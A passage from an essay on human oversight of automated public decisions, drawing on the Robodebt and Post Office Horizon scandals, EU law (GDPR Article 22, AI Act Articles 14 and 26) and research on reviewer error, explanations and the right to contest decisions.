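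The letters didn't clearly explain the averaging, so there was some secrecy, but the larger problem was that the people who could see that a debt was false had no authority over the scheme, and those with authority didn't meet the casual workers whose incomes they were averaging. This differs from the opacity that Burrell attributes to the scale of learned models. A plain sentence in each letter, saying "We have assumed that you earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year", would have helped a great deal, while publishing the source code would have helped very little.

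Horizon combined ordinary technical complexity with secrecy. To diagnose the fault at Dalmellington, a sub-postmistress would have needed Fujitsu's error records, not just a sentence in a letter, and probably an expert to read them.

### When people understand the software and use it anyway

People may make a bad decision because they misunderstand the software, but they can also understand it and have a reason to ignore what they know. Their actions after they get better information can help show which it was. A helpline worker who told callers in 2003 that the Post Office's Horizon system was sound may simply have believed it. In July 2013, however, the barrister Simon Clarke advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer, whose evidence had supported its prosecutions, had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office did not tell the people it had already convicted. According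 to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, it later spent more than £100 million trying to stop sub-postmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault. Better training in how software fails would not have prevented this.

The Robodebt software did what its designers wanted. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the social services department had legal advice in 2014 that averaging was probably unlawful without new legislation. The proposal that went to ministers the next year left out the need to change the law. The scheme also promised large savings. An official who understood the arithmetic could still carry out an unlawful policy, so the remedy had to come from lawyers, tribunals and ministers rather than a better explanation of the software.

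### The right to a human decision

European law is meant to prevent such harm partly by keeping people involved. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

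Article 22 leaves a large gap because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Data protection authorities say that a human who approves the output without examining it doesn't count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change it. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. But Article 22 would not have helped Jo Hamilton even if it had existed in 2006, because she was investigated, charged and sentenced by people who believed Horizon.

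Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

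These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, from The National Law Review (July 2026), reports that an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and welfare benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, the act would probably not cover a scheme like Robodebt. According to the act's introduction, it shouldn't cover systems that only carry out rules written by people, and dividing by 26 is such a rule.

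### Green's objection

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some require that officials be able to overrule the software, and others require officials' involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that most people are unable to provide the oversight these policies rely on. In the research he reviews, people follow bad advice, reject good advice and seldom improve on the software by overriding it.

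He also argues that human oversight can do harm by making bad software acceptable. An agency that couldn't justify an unreliable system on its own merits can buy it anyway, because an official will supposedly catch the errors. When the official misses one, she takes the blame instead of the agency or the vendor. Drivers of partly automated cars are in a similar position.

Oversight could introduce more errors than it corrects. Suppose software decides 100,000 cases and gets 5% wrong. If reviewers correct 30% of the errors but also overturn 2% of the correct decisions, they fix 1,500 errors and introduce 1,900.

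errors left: 5,000 × 0.7 = 3,500

errors added: 95,000 × 0.02 = 1,900

The total is 5,400, which is 400 more than without reviewers. The reviewers would lower the total only if they overturned fewer than about 1.6% of the correct decisions.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their proposed form of oversight will work, and submit both to public review before adopting the system. He doesn't conclude that agencies should let software decide alone.

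### Testing oversight and designing it better

Green's objection is decisive if people are poor overseers by nature, but not if their working conditions make them so. Some field evidence suggests that working conditions are the cause. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied workers who answered calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Software showed them a risk score for each family, and for a time a glitch made some of the scores wrong. The workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, though they didn't know about the glitch. They had also heard the caller and could look up the family's records, whereas participants in laboratory experiments often have only the software's output to go on.

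*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) says an effective overseer needs four things: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to do the job, and the right intentions. By this standard, the judge in Castleton's case had the power but not the facts. Senior people at the Post Office had the power and could have obtained the facts, but the organisation put its efforts into defending Horizon. Colleen Taylor had the facts and the right intentions but not the power. Article 14's warning about automation bias would not have helped any of them much.

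Johann Laux argues in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024) that institutions should assume overseers are fallible and build in checks on them, such as collective decisions, limited terms and the possibility of going to court. This approach accounts for Green's evidence while keeping human oversight. It costs more, though, and committee members who all see the same screen may make the same mistake.

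Testing the officials who check decisions is the most direct reply, and it is close to what Green asks for. An agency can mix cases with known answers into an official's normal work and count how many errors she corrects and how many correct decisions she overturns. For Robodebt, the cases of a few dozen casual workers with complete payslips would have been enough. Such a test can't find faults that nobody suspects, because somebody must know the right answers first, and it won't help if the agency doesn't want to look for errors.

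### What people need in order to object

The person affected by a decision knows things that no official does. The woman in the example knows which months she worked. A right to contest the decision lets her use this knowledge, but only if she learns which assumptions the decision was based on.

The EU's Court of Justice considered what such people should be told in a case from Austria, where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be acceptable. This method suits a credit score because the customer can check whether her income or address is wrong. It would not have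 helped Hamilton in the Horizon case, since she could not have used it to check anything if told that a smaller shortfall would have spared her a prosecution.

People seem to care about more than whether a human is involved. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) asked 267 people to judge imaginary loan decisions. The decisions varied in whether the applicant received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the process, and whether the applicant could contest the outcome. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. Both perceptions contributed to how fair the decision seemed overall. There was no evidence that human oversight made a difference.

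The participants had no loan at stake and were only given a description of the oversight. Someone who speaks to an attentive official might feel differently. The kind of explanation can also matter. Binns and colleagues, in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), found that when people could compare several styles of explanation, they thought a decision less fair if the explanation pointed to a similar past case. Someone who wants the decision to depend on her own circumstances has good reason to dislike being judged by another person's case, and even more reason to dislike being judged by an average.

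A decision can seem fair and still be wrong. A polite letter with a plausible explanation might have led more Australians to pay debts they didn't owe. Testing whether people who read an explanation can spot a wrong decision is therefore more useful than asking whether they find the decision fair. Researchers could give claimants letters about real and false debts, along with the payslips, and count how many of the false debts they dispute.

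Objecting also takes time, so a claimant who faces a false debt of $300 may reasonably pay it rather than spend days looking for old payslips. If the agency takes her silence as agreement, it will conclude that its software is accurate. To avoid this, the agency could check a random sample of undisputed decisions and take on the work of proving debts itself, as officials did when they still phoned employers.
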